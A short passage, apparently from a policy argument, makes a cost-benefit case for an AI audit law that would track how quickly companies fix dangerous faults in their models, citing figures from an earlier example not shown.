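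An audit law could help show whether safety research works, if auditors measured how quickly companies were fixing dangerous faults in their models. In the earlier example, learning this was worth 0.42 points. If audits had just a 1% chance of revealing it in time, that alone would be worth about 340,000 lives, almost fifty times the benefit needed to cover the highest bill for auditors.
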